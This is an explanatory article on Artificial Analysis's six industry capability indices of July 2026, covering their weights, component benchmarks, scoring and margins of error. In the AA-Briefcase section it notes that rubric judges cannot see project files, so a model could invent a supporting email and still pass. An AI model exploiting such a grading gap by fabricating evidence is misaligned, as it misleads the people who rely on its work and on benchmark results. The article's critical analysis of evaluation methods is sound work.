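# The Artificial Analysis industry capability indices and Claude Fable 5's lead at launch

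## What did Artificial Analysis release in July 2026?

Around July 8, 2026, Artificial Analysis, a San Francisco company that tests AI models and publishes the results, released six rankings that it calls capability indices. Each index scores models for one field of work: finance and accounting, legal, healthcare and medical, strategy and operations, engineering, or economics. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 took first place in all six, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, though it cost far more per task than some lower-ranked models.

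Artificial Analysis released the indices no later than July 9. The Decoder's report on them cited a leaderboard of July 7, and The Decoder expected OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 the next day. Artificial Analysis (2026) later wrote that GPT-5.6 arrived within two days of July 8, so the report must have appeared between July 7 and July 9.

Some accounts speak of eight indices. Artificial Analysis already had a Coding Index, for programming, and an Agentic Index, for tasks in which a model takes many steps with tools such as a file system or a browser. The Decoder counted these two along with the six newcomers, and Fable 5 led them as well. The company's own descriptions of the six, in Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indices*, come down to this:

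| Index | Abilities it covers |
|---|---|
| Finance & Accounting | Financial knowledge, mathematical reasoning, analysis of long documents, reporting |
| Strategy & Ops | Business knowledge, multi-step office work, dealing with customers |
| Legal | Legal knowledge, document analysis, reasoning over long texts, avoiding invented answers |
| Healthcare & Medical | Clinical knowledge, clinical reasoning, multi-step work, avoiding invented answers |
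| Engineering | Engineering knowledge, quantitative reasoning, multi-step work, use of a command-line terminal |
| Economics | Economics knowledge, quantitative reasoning, multi-step work, analysis of long documents |

The same few abilities keep coming back. Apart from the specialist knowledge, an index is largely a new mixture of familiar ingredients.

Model names in these rankings usually include a reasoning effort label, as in "GPT-5.5 (xhigh)", which shows how much the model was set to work through a problem before answering. Developers bill by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one, and higher effort generally uses more tokens. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, at each of its five settings. Output rose from 13.1 million tokens at the lowest setting to 143.7 million at the highest, and the score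 on the company's general index rose from 58 to 66. At the second-highest setting, the model scored 65 and cost $2.72 per task, compared with $3.76 at the highest. A rank therefore applies to a model at a particular setting, and may not hold for a buyer who runs the same model at lower effort.

The rankings also distinguish proprietary models from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The charts in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* have a separate category for open-weight models whose license restricts commercial use. This distinction matters to a law firm or bank that hopes to run an open-weight model on its own machines.

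### The company and its customers

In 2023 Micah Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant on top of language models. Each step of the program needed a model that was good enough and no more expensive than necessary, but hardly anyone was independently comparing models on quality, speed and cost together. Hill-Smith and George Cameron built a website to do this. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026), they recalled that it was a side project and that the tests cost them a few hundred dollars of their own money. The site went public in January 2024, and two years later the company had just over 20 staff. Hill-Smith is now chief executive and Cameron is chief product officer. By August 2026 the company reported that it had tested more than 500 models, according to AI Engineer's *Artificial Analysis*.

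From the start, the founders ran every test themselves instead of collecting the scores that laboratories published. Laboratories prompt their models differently, which can decide the ranking when the leaders are only a few points apart. Hill-Smith gave the example of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, for which Google used an elaborate prompting method to report a higher score than OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Running all models the same way removes that advantage.

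The public site is free. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that Artificial Analysis makes its money from enterprises that subscribe to reports and advice on choosing AI products, and from AI companies that want private tests of what they have built. "No one pays to be on the website," Hill-Smith said. But the company's services page invites model laboratories to ask about "private benchmarking and launch support", so a laboratory whose models compete in the public rankings can also be a paying client.

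Artificial Analysis also tests some models before the public can use them. It evaluated Fable 5 before launch, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Later in July, Artificial Analysis wrote in *Opus 5* (2026) that it had "supported Anthropic to evaluate" Claude Opus 5 before its release. Early access lets Artificial Analysis publish scores on launch day, which suits both it and the laboratory. It also makes cheating possible, because the laboratory provides a private connection to the model and nothing guarantees that customers will later get the same one.

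Artificial Analysis addresses this with what it calls a mystery shopper policy. Staff register accounts under other domains and use them to run both the ability tests and the speed tests, so that the laboratories can't tell who is testing their models. The company tells the laboratories about the policy. Hill-Smith said that none has objected, because each wants to be sure that its competitors can't manipulate the results either.

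This seems a sensible check on swapped models, but it can't do much about laboratories aiming for whatever evaluators measure, a subtler problem that Hill-Smith raised in the same interview. Their researchers can raise a score without using the test questions and without making the model much better at anything else. Hill-Smith saw no solution except to keep building new tests.

Artificial Analysis lists its backers on its site, including Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who took the company into their AI Grant startup program, and Guillermo Rauch, the founder of the web-hosting company Vercel. In September 2026 Vercel, NVIDIA, IBM and Collinear AI became the four launch partners in a new alliance for testing models on cyber defense. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a Cyber Index at the same time, and its three benchmarks include material from partners. NVIDIA also makes models that appear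 in Artificial Analysis's general rankings. Hill-Smith had anticipated such arrangements in January, saying the company was comfortable with them given the right disclosure, and the company disclosed this one.

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself and says nobody can buy a place or a better result, but it takes money from the industry it ranks. Much of the public detail about its safeguards comes from its founders, and Shawn Wang, the podcast host who interviewed them, is also one of its backers. None of this is evidence that anyone has distorted a score. Arena, a separate platform where users compare models' answers blind, provides a partial outside check on the July release. It ranked Fable 5 first for text, code and agentic work on July 7. Arena's users aren't grading legal memos or audits, so the agreement supports Fable 5's general strength more than its place in any one profession.

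### Why one general score was not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number, usually as a weighted average. Artificial Analysis had published a general composite index, the Intelligence Index, well before July. Hill-Smith called it the best single number for how smart a model is, but said it doesn't tell the whole story. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* likewise describes the index as a useful synthesis that may not suit every purpose.

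An average score hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Suppose one model scores 80 on specialist knowledge and 40 on multi-step office work, and another scores 40 and 80. With equal weights, both average 60. A buyer who cares three times as much about knowledge should give it three times the weight, which puts the first model at 70 and the second at 50.

Real models differ in this way, for example in how often they hallucinate, or confidently state things that are false or made up. Cameron told Latent Space that the company had found no strong correlation between a model's general intelligence and how readily it admits that it doesn't know something. A lawyer who needs real case citations could easily go wrong by picking the model with the highest general score.

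The general score, the Intelligence Index, was also becoming less useful for separating the leading models. The version in use at the July launch dated from June 16, when Artificial Analysis (2026) gave agentic tasks more weight and added harder tests. Fable 5 led the index by four points in early June. By July 17, about a week after the industry indices appeared, Artificial Analysis put that lead at one point and counted six laboratories with a model above 50, up from two in early June. The top three models, from three different laboratories, scored 60, 59 and 57. In January Hill-Smith had put the index's margin of error at about one point either way, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that Fable 5 was better than the next model.

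Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had also reported in the spring that the gap between the best models was shrinking and that competition was moving toward cost, reliability and practical usefulness.

Buyers also complained about what benchmarks contained, as many of the older ones resemble school exams. Fortune's *AI models are already as good as experts at half of tasks* (2025) contrasted a multiple-choice bar exam question with a task from GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI had just published. The GDPval task requires the model to write a 3,500-word memo on a point of Delaware company law. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped create GDPval's tasks, which span 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis soon built its own version, and by January 2026 Hill-Smith was describing the link to economically valuable work as extremely important to the company. Scores by profession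 were a fairly natural next step for a firm that sells advice to enterprises, though there is only indirect evidence that customers asked for these six in particular.

### What the company took from O\*NET

To define legal work for its legal score, Artificial Analysis used the Occupational Information Network (O\*NET), a database that the US Department of Labor maintains. O\*NET describes more than 900 occupations by their tasks and the skills and knowledge they require, and it holds roughly 20,000 task statements. The program continuously collects new data to keep the descriptions current.

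O\*NET is a conventional choice. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026), a report to the O\*NET program, examined 19 core studies of how AI affects work and found that 16 used O\*NET data. Most research of this kind tries to estimate how far AI might change or take over an occupation, whereas Artificial Analysis uses the job descriptions to decide how much each ability should count when it grades a model.

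Artificial Analysis starts from O\*NET's occupational categories, according to the company's account as reported by The Decoder. It derives skills such as financial modeling, contract analysis and clinical decision support from the job tasks in each field. It then chooses benchmarks for those skills and weights them by how often each skill comes up in the field. For example, if lawyers look up doctrine more often than they work through long sets of documents, legal knowledge gets a larger share of the legal score.

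In the November 2026 version of its methodology, Artificial Analysis puts this a little more loosely, writing that the weights "draw on an O\*NET-style taxonomy of work activities". That could mean O\*NET's actual records or a list modeled on them. The methodology gives the final weights but not the task counts behind them, so an outsider can't redo the calculation. Every weight is also a multiple of five percentage points. Raw frequencies would be unlikely to produce such round numbers, so the company must have rounded them or used its judgment at some stage.

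Frequency is a debatable measure of importance. A doctor may only occasionally see a dangerous drug interaction, but a mistake with one can do more harm than a hundred badly written letters. Artificial Analysis does give weight to avoiding fabrication in its medical, legal and financial scores, which partly addresses this concern, but a hospital that sees the risks differently would still want different weights.

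The O\*NET database informs the weights, but the questions come from benchmarks, most of which are used for several fields. In the November version, two of them count toward all six indices. A high healthcare score therefore doesn't mean that a model has worked through the tasks O\*NET lists for nurses or pharmacists.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* suggests that no existing collection of tests would allow that anyway. Mercor produces its own benchmarks, so it has some interest in pointing out gaps. It matched 29 public benchmarks to O\*NET's task list and found that they covered 924 of 18,797 tasks. Only 208 of 923 occupations had at least one task with five or more test prompts. Coverage was best in some of the fields that Artificial Analysis chose, with 5 of 7 legal occupations and 33 of 48 in business and finance, compared with 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners.

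## How is an index score calculated?

A capability index is a weighted average of a model's scores on several benchmarks, the index's component tests. The company puts each score on a scale from 0 to 100, multiplies it by the weight of the test, and adds up the products:

index score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each *s* is a score on one component, and each *w* is that component's weight. The weights in an index add up to 100%.

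According to Artificial Analysis' *Legal Index*, the legal score has six parts. With the November 2026 weights, an imaginary model with the scores below would get 55:

| Part of the Legal Index | Weight | Invented score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal knowledge | 30% | 50 | 15.0 |
| Agentic knowledge work | 25% | 60 | 15.0 |
| Reasoning | 15% | 40 | 6.0 |
| Non-hallucination | 15% | 70 | 10.5 |
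| Long context | 10% | 60 | 6.0 |
| Tool use | 5% | 50 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **55.0** |

The legal knowledge and non-hallucination scores both come from AA-Omniscience, a large set of factual questions. Ten more points on each would raise the total by 4.5, to 59.5, while ten more points on tool use would add only 0.5.

An average also lets a strength make up for a weakness. If the imaginary model's non-hallucination score fell from 70 to 10, its index score would drop nine points, but it could regain them by scoring 80 instead of 50 on legal knowledge. A law firm might not accept that trade, since a single invented case can ruin a court filing. Artificial Analysis is stricter in Harvey LAB-AA, a separate test of legal assignments built with the legal AI company Harvey. A task with a material hallucination gets no credit in that test, however good the rest of the work is.

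### Putting different tests on one scale

Most component scores start out as percentages. AA-Omniscience accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly, as is the score on HLE-Diamond, a set of hard academic questions. On GDP.pdf, which asks about long documents, a grader checks each answer against a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria. The score is the all-pass rate, the share of attempts that meet every criterion, so an answer that misses one criterion out of 13 earns no credit. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of office tasks in simulated business software, a model earns partial credit for the objectives it completes, but nothing if it breaks one of the task's guardrails.

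A score of 60 may be much harder to reach on one of these tests than on another. A Legal score of 64 also does not mean that a model can do 64% of legal work.

The non-hallucination score is 100 minus the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines that rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 10 wrongly and declines the other 30, its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, and its non-hallucination score is 75. A model that declined every question would score 0 for accuracy and 100 for non-hallucination, and the 100 would add 15 points to its Legal Index score. Something like this happens in practice. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the three lowest hallucination rates on the leaderboard, at 8%.

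*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark with a single headline score that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, so it can fall below zero. The capability indices score accuracy and non-hallucination separately, so both stay between 0 and 100 and the balance between them can differ from field to field.

AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, doesn't produce a percentage at all. Its result is an Elo rating, a relative score computed from head-to-head comparisons of outputs, much like the ratings of chess players. Artificial Analysis turns comparisons into a component score in four steps:

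1. AI judges compare two models' work on the same task, separately for the quality of the analysis and for presentation, and pick a winner or declare a tie.
2. A program converts the models' rubric results into artificial matches, so that these results can count in the rating too.
3. A statistical model finds the ratings that best fit the matches, allowing for the quality of the judges. The company sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000, and all other ratings are relative to it.
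4. The company converts a rating *R* to a score of 100 × (*R* − 500) / 2000. Ratings below 500 count as 0 and ratings above 2500 as 100.

GPT-5.5 at medium effort therefore scores 25, and every 20 Elo points are worth one point on the common scale. The company documents this conversion for its general Intelligence Index. The industry indices presumably use the same conversion, since their methodology refers to that documentation for scoring details.

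Elo ratings change as new opponents are added. To keep old index scores stable, the company freezes a model's rating when adding it to the index and keeps the range of 500 to 2500 fixed for long periods.

The choice of range also affects how much an evaluation influences the rankings. After the November model releases, the top 15 entries in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ran from 1653 to 1811, a spread of less than eight points after conversion. With a range of 500 to 2000, the same ratings would spread over more than ten points, giving AA-Briefcase a third more influence on the rankings with no change in its official weight.

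More generally, a test on which models differ widely affects their ranking more than its weight suggests. If two models are 5 points apart on AA-Briefcase and 40 apart on non-hallucination, AA-Briefcase accounts for 1.25 points of difference between them on the Legal Index and non-hallucination for 6, even though AA-Briefcase has the larger weight.

### The weights in November 2026

Artificial Analysis listed these weights on November 26, 2026:

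| Component | Finance & Accounting | Strategy & Ops | Legal | Healthcare & Medical | Engineering | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 25% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 15% | 5% | 15% | 10% | – | – |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 30% | 30% | 25% | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| HLE-Diamond (academic questions) | 15% | – | 15% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
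| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 10% | 35% | 5% | 15% | – | – |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 5% | 10% | – | – | 15% |
| MLCR-AA (medical records) | – | – | – | 15% | – | – |
| CritPt v2 and Terminal-Bench-Science (research problems) | – | – | – | – | 20% | – |
| Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode (programming) | – | – | – | – | 15% | – |

The July results used different weights from these. Artificial Analysis (2026) added HLE-Diamond and the current version of AA-Omniscience to the Intelligence Index only in late October. In an earlier set of Artificial Analysis weights, legal knowledge counted for 35% and non-hallucination for 10%.

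Two components of the Engineering Index are pairs of tests, and Artificial Analysis doesn't say how it divides the 20% or the 15% within each pair. Details can also change within days. On November 24 the company listed Terminal-Bench 4.0 for engineering, and two days later it listed version 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks but updated programs for checking the results.

### How much the indices share

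AA-Omniscience makes up 45% of the Legal Index, 40% of Finance & Accounting, 35% of Healthcare & Medical and 30% of each of the other three. AA-Briefcase is in all six indices. Only MLCR-AA, the medical records test, is absent from the general Intelligence Index, so the industry scores come mostly from the general index's tests, with new weights and, in some cases, a narrower selection of questions.

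Two of the shared tests have such a selection. The law index counts only the law questions in AA-Omniscience, and the finance index counts only the finance tasks in AutomationBench-AA. The company lists no such selection for AA-Briefcase, HLE-Diamond or GDP.pdf in any index. The next table shows how much of each index comes from the profession itself or something fairly close to it.

| Index | Parts closest to the profession | Share of index |
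|---|---|---|
| Finance & Accounting | Business questions; finance tasks in business software | 50% |
| Strategy & Ops | Business questions; operations, HR, marketing, sales and support tasks in business software | 65% |
| Legal | Law questions | 45% |
| Healthcare & Medical | Health questions; medical records | 50% |
| Engineering | Questions on science, engineering and mathematics; research and programming tests | 65% |
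| Economics | Business questions | 30% |

Some of these shares overstate how much of an index is specific to its field. In the Economics Index, "economics knowledge" is the accuracy score on AA-Omniscience's business questions, which is also the knowledge score for Finance & Accounting and for Strategy & Ops. The remaining 70% of the index isn't specific to economics. The Engineering Index's knowledge score covers every question on science, engineering and mathematics, and only 9 of the 70 Terminal-Bench-Science tasks come from the engineering sciences. The tool-use part of the Legal Index consists of support and operations tasks, which also appear in the Healthcare & Medical Index.

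The company's descriptions of the components can mislead. AA-Briefcase has only one set of 91 tasks, from four projects in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. Yet Artificial Analysis mentions "matter-management workflows" when describing it under Legal, and "EHR/pharmacy workflows" (EHR means electronic health records) under Healthcare & Medical. At best, the company is hoping that skill at the four projects carries over to law offices and pharmacies. Five indices use HLE-Diamond to measure "reasoning", but half of its 1,000 questions test knowledge, and the company doesn't say whether it leaves those out.

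The overlap between two indices varies by pair. When only identical scores are counted, Finance & Accounting and Economics share 75% of their weight: 25 percentage points from business accuracy, 30 from AA-Briefcase, 15 from HLE-Diamond and 5 from GDP.pdf. Legal and Healthcare & Medical share 40%. Strategy & Ops and Engineering share 15%, all from AA-Briefcase.

Because the indices overlap this much, a model can lead all six by scoring higher on a single test. Suppose two models tie on everything except AA-Briefcase, where one is ten points ahead. That model would lead Finance & Accounting, Strategy & Ops and Economics by 3 points, Legal and Healthcare & Medical by 2.5, and Engineering by 1.5.

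Even scores on the specialist parts are probably correlated, since a model that does better on law will often do better on medicine. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one score meant to measure a broad underlying capability, and compares it to an IQ test. Artificial Analysis also has a single scale, the Progress Index, for comparing models released years apart. Neither would be very useful if results on different tests were only weakly correlated.

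So Claude Fable 5's sweep in July is better evidence of one broad lead than of six separate leads in professional fields. The runner-up was usually the same model too, with The Decoder reporting that Claude Opus 4.8 came second in six of the eight indices (the six professional ones plus those for coding and agentic tasks). The overlaps between indices in July may have differed from November's, but the earlier legal index also gave general tests heavy weight.

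Leading one index doesn't guarantee leading another that overlaps with it, however. After the November releases, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored 65 in Artificial Analysis' *Finance & Accounting Index*. In Economics, which shares three-quarters of its weight with that index, Fable 5.2 scored 67 and Neon no more than 63. Non-hallucination and business software count toward the finance score but not the economics score, so they may have helped Neon catch up. Non-hallucination is a plausible explanation because two other Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. Economics also gives more weight to HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf, which may have helped Fable 5.2.

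### Where judgment enters the weights

Whether the company used O\*NET's own records or only an "O\*NET-style taxonomy", it started from an organized list of work activities. That is reasonable, because such a list ties the weights to work people do and describes different fields in the same terms. But the list doesn't contain percentages, and deriving them from it takes several decisions.

One is which occupations belong to a field. The example workflows for Finance & Accounting include a delayed software rollout, a study of consumer preferences and a warehouse with too many picking errors, none of which is accounting. O\*NET groups accountants with project managers, market researchers and logisticians, which may be why these workflows were included. A stalled month-end close, a typical accounting problem, appears in the *Strategy & Ops Index*.

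"How often" is also ambiguous. It could mean the number of task descriptions that involve an ability, the number of people who do those tasks, or the hours they spend on them. Most tasks also need more than one ability. Advising a client on a contract takes legal knowledge, reasoning and careful reading, so the totals depend on whether the task counts once or three times.

The weight for non-hallucination is the hardest to explain by counting tasks, because avoiding invented facts is more a requirement of almost any task than a task in itself. It makes up 15% of the finance score but none of the economics or engineering scores, even though made-up figures matter to economists as well as accountants.

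Someone must also choose a test for each ability. Harvey LAB-AA contains 120 private legal tasks from 24 practice areas, but it isn't part of the Legal Index. Artificial Analysis also runs HealthBench Professional, which consists of 525 conversations with clinicians, but doesn't include it in the healthcare score. The company may have good reasons for leaving these tests out, such as cost, but those reasons can't come from task frequencies.

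The company doesn't list the occupations it used or show how it matched tasks to abilities, so outsiders can't tell how much of a weight comes from O\*NET and how much from judgment. The revision of the legal weights suggests that judgment plays a sizable part, because lawyers' work is unlikely to have changed enough in a few months to explain moving five percentage points from knowledge to non-hallucination. That revision alone changes the score of the imaginary model that scored 55 by one point.

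In the company's defense, any method would involve choices like these, and publishing the weights lets a buyer substitute others. If one model beats another on every component, it ranks higher under any set of weights. The weights affect the order only when each model scores higher on some components, so that is when it would help most to know how they were chosen.

### What a gap of one or two points means

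The company gives no margin of error for the six indices. In January, Hill-Smith estimated the Intelligence Index's margin at about one point either way. An industry index has fewer component tests and uses only some of the AA-Omniscience questions, so its margin is probably wider.

The company does publish confidence intervals for AA-Briefcase of roughly 10 Elo points in each direction, which is half a point on the common scale and no more than 0.15 points on any index. The three leading models after the November releases were Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1811, Claude Opus 5.5 at 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1781. The gap between first and third place is worth less than half a point on any index.

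These intervals probably understate the uncertainty. For Code2Video-AA, another test with Elo ratings, Artificial Analysis notes that the intervals reflect only the sampling of comparisons, not variation between tasks or repeated runs. The same may well be true of AA-Briefcase, where each model attempts each task only once. Tests that a model takes once make up 90% of the Legal Index. The company normally runs reasoning models at a setting that leaves some randomness in their answers, so a second run would give a slightly different score.

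The number of questions also limits precision. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions in six domains, half as many as the original version. If 500 of them are about law, a model that gets 60% right has a margin of error of about 4 points either way on legal knowledge, at 95% confidence. Its non-hallucination score would be based on the 200 questions it didn't get right, so a score of 75 would have a margin of about 6 points. After weighting, these two margins combine to about 1.6 points of uncertainty on the Legal Index, not counting error from the other tests. Some of this error cancels out when comparing two models that answered the same questions, but not all of it, because they won't miss exactly the same ones.

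Grading is another source of error. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of its tests, including AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam, the predecessor of HLE-Diamond. Most models' Intelligence Index scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points though the model hadn't changed. A single grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, now marks the tests that make up 70% of the Legal Index, and repeating the tests wouldn't remove any bias in its grading.

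Finally, the index pages show scores as whole numbers, so a 64 and a 63 can be almost two points apart or practically equal. Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 had these scores on the Legal Index after the November releases, and they give a law firm little reason to choose Neon. A two-point gap is somewhat better evidence, but it is still smaller than the jump in Muse Spark 1.2's score under a new grader. Fable 5.2's lead in Economics, at least four displayed points over other companies' models, is harder to attribute to chance.

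## What do the underlying tests ask a model to do?

The tests behind the indices range from one-line factual questions to office projects that take a model hundreds of steps. The table lists them roughly in order of weight. Artificial Analysis used GDPval-AA and AA-LCR in earlier versions of the indices, but neither now counts toward any of the six.

| Test | Maker | Items | Grading | Are the questions public? |
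|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Artificial Analysis | 3,000 questions | AI model with an answer key | Only a sample |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Artificial Analysis and industry experts | 91 tasks | AI judges | No |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | OpenAI | 220 tasks | AI judges | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 1,000 questions | AI model with an answer key | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Zapier | 657 tasks | Programs | No |
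| GDP.pdf | Surge AI | 100 tasks | AI judge with a rubric | Yes |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | Artificial Analysis | 100 questions | AI model with an answer key | Yes |
| MLCR-AA | Wisedocs | 60 questions | Three AI judges | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Academic physicists | 40 problems | The makers' server | The list of 40 is secret |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Stanford researchers, the Laude Institute and volunteers | 66 tasks | Programs | Yes |
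| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Stanford researchers and outside scientists | 70 tasks | Programs | Yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Cognition and software maintainers | 132 tasks | Programs and an AI judge | No |

The last column matters because laboratories can train models on published questions, either on purpose or because web pages that quote them end up in the training data. A private test set, whose questions stay unpublished, makes this much harder, but outsiders can't check it for mistakes.

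### AA-Omniscience: factual recall

AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall without documents, tools or the web. In one question, the model must name the county that contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case (Faulkner County). The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics.

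A program using OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the original questions. According to Jackson and colleagues, it took facts from official documentation and other established sources, turned them into questions, and filtered out those that were too easy, too similar or ambiguous. People reviewed the results. One draft question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases could be correct answers, so the program narrowed the question to a Privy Council case from 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, because answering it requires knowledge of a particular web page, not of Python.

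Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's role in writing the questions could favor OpenAI's models if its phrasing suits them, and they suggest using several models to write future questions. Despite any such advantage, OpenAI's models now trail Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest accuracy, at 79%. All the questions are in English and many of the sources are American or British, so a high score on law is weak evidence of how well a model knows, say, Brazilian law.

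The model is told to give only the answer, and to say so when it doesn't know. A second model then marks the response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct because it isn't precise enough, and 28.0 is incorrect. Some rules are strict, so if the right answer is software version "1.5.0", then "1.5" is incorrect and raises the hallucination rate as much as an invented answer would.

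Most tests of this kind count only correct answers, so a guess costs nothing. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that this gives laboratories a reason to train models to attempt everything. That can be useful in programming, where a failed attempt may do little harm, but a model should never make up facts. The headline score therefore subtracts a point for each wrong answer:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

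Partial answers and refusals score zero. The penalty for wrong answers changed the ranking considerably in the first results, from November 2025. GPT-5 at high effort got 39% of the questions right, and Claude 4.1 Opus got 36%. But GPT-5 answered wrongly on 81% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 49% of all questions, for a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score of the 36 models, at only 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues list as a limitation, though all 36 models attempted at least 42% of the questions.

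The non-hallucination score in the industry indices depends only on the questions that a model didn't get right, so a model with a better score can still give more false answers overall. In Artificial Analysis' current results, Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right, which gives it a poor non-hallucination score. A hypothetical model with 40% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 25% would have a better non-hallucination score but would answer 15% of all questions wrongly.

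A more basic objection is that a lawyer would look up the answer about the Arkansas farm. Jackson and colleagues reply that a model needs knowledge to search well, for instance to recognize an acronym, and that a knowledgeable model has to search less often. This is plausible, but AA-Omniscience can't confirm it because the models have no search tool. The early results do support scoring each field separately, since Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health.

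For version 1.1, the company removed the 600 questions it had already published and others that had become too easy. It also corrected some questions, added new ones and released a new public sample. Across 86 models, scores on public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points. This suggests that the sample represents the private questions well, but it isn't strong evidence that nobody trains on the public ones. The comparison dates from the launch of version 1.1, before laboratories had much time to use the new sample. The company also chose the original sample so that its results would match those of the full set. If it did the same again, some of the agreement comes from that selection.

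### AA-Briefcase: long office projects

AA-Briefcase, the other test in all six indices, is much closer to office work. It has four projects that each run for several simulated weeks, with up to five tasks a week. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), the projects come with nearly 2,000 files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. A model has to use this material, some of which is contradictory, to produce finished work such as a financial model, a board presentation or a design mock-up. Experts from companies including Google, McKinsey & Company and Boston Consulting Group spent months developing the tasks.

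The model works in an isolated computing environment with no internet access. It can run code, look at images if it accepts them, and take up to 500 turns before it submits its files or gives up. Each task is a separate run, so the model doesn't see its earlier submissions, and for later tasks the company may supply standard versions of the earlier work. This is fairer because an early mistake can't spoil later tasks, but it also means that AA-Briefcase doesn't test whether a model can stay consistent through a long project or notice and fix its own earlier mistakes.

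Artificial Analysis calculates the Elo rating from rubric results and judges' comparisons of analysis and presentation. The rubric covers points with a definite answer, such as whether the model used the right evidence and reached the right conclusion.

Claude Fable 5 led the June results with a rating of 1587, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 1356. Under the usual Elo formula, a gap of 231 points means that the higher-rated model wins about 79% of comparisons. Fable 5 cost a little over $31 per task, about three times as much as Opus 4.8 at $10.40. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 came third, about 90 points below Opus 4.8, for less than a quarter of Opus 4.8's cost. DeepSeek V4 Flash was much weaker but cost only about four cents per task. (The June ratings aren't comparable with November's, because the company has since changed how it fits them.)

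Even Fable 5 met every rubric criterion on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). This measure is strict, since a board presentation that fails because of one missing figure may need only a quick correction. But on 31 tasks no model met more than half of the criteria, and that work would probably need more extensive changes.

Weaker models tended to overlook files, submit something unusable, or submit nothing. Stronger models more often missed one of several requirements, sometimes because it was hidden in the source files. Models that passed at least 30% of the checks overall passed about 55% of those that needed only the task prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files.

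The first of the grading's two weaknesses is that AI judges may be biased, and two of the rating's three components depend on which submission a judge prefers. The company's main safeguard is to use three judges, currently from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But only one judge decides each comparison, so the other two can't correct a biased decision. All three companies also have models in the ranking, while Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no judge of their own. Artificial Analysis reports minimal bias toward the judges' own model families on its legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, but judges there mark pass-or-fail criteria, which leaves less room for personal preference than choosing the better-looking of two presentations.

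Some of what the judges reward looks like good practice. In June, the two models with the best presentation scores, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, inspected images of their work about 21 and 12 times per task respectively, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hardly ever did. Still, a buyer who wants correct figures in a plain document should give presentation less weight than the combined rating does.

The second weakness is that the rubric judges see the submission but not the project files. Their instructions are not to fail a citation just because they can't check it. A model could therefore invent a supporting email and pass, unless another criterion exposes the error.

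All 91 tasks are private. The company has published a fifth project, on due diligence, as an example that doesn't count toward the scores. One of the project's deliverables is a PDF market overview.

### GDPval-AA: assignments from 44 occupations

GDPval-AA consists of 220 shorter, unconnected assignments that OpenAI published as part of GDPval. They cover 44 occupations, with an average of five assignments for each. In an earlier version of the finance index, GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase together made up 30% of the weight.

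Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one assignment, for an audio technician on tour with a band. The technician has to draw a one-page stage plan showing the positions of five musicians and their microphones, amplifiers and monitor speakers. The two lead singers use in-ear monitors but also want speakers in front of them, the drummer sings but has no in-ear monitor, and the bass player also plays the accordion. The plan must have numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top of the page and the front of the stage at the bottom.

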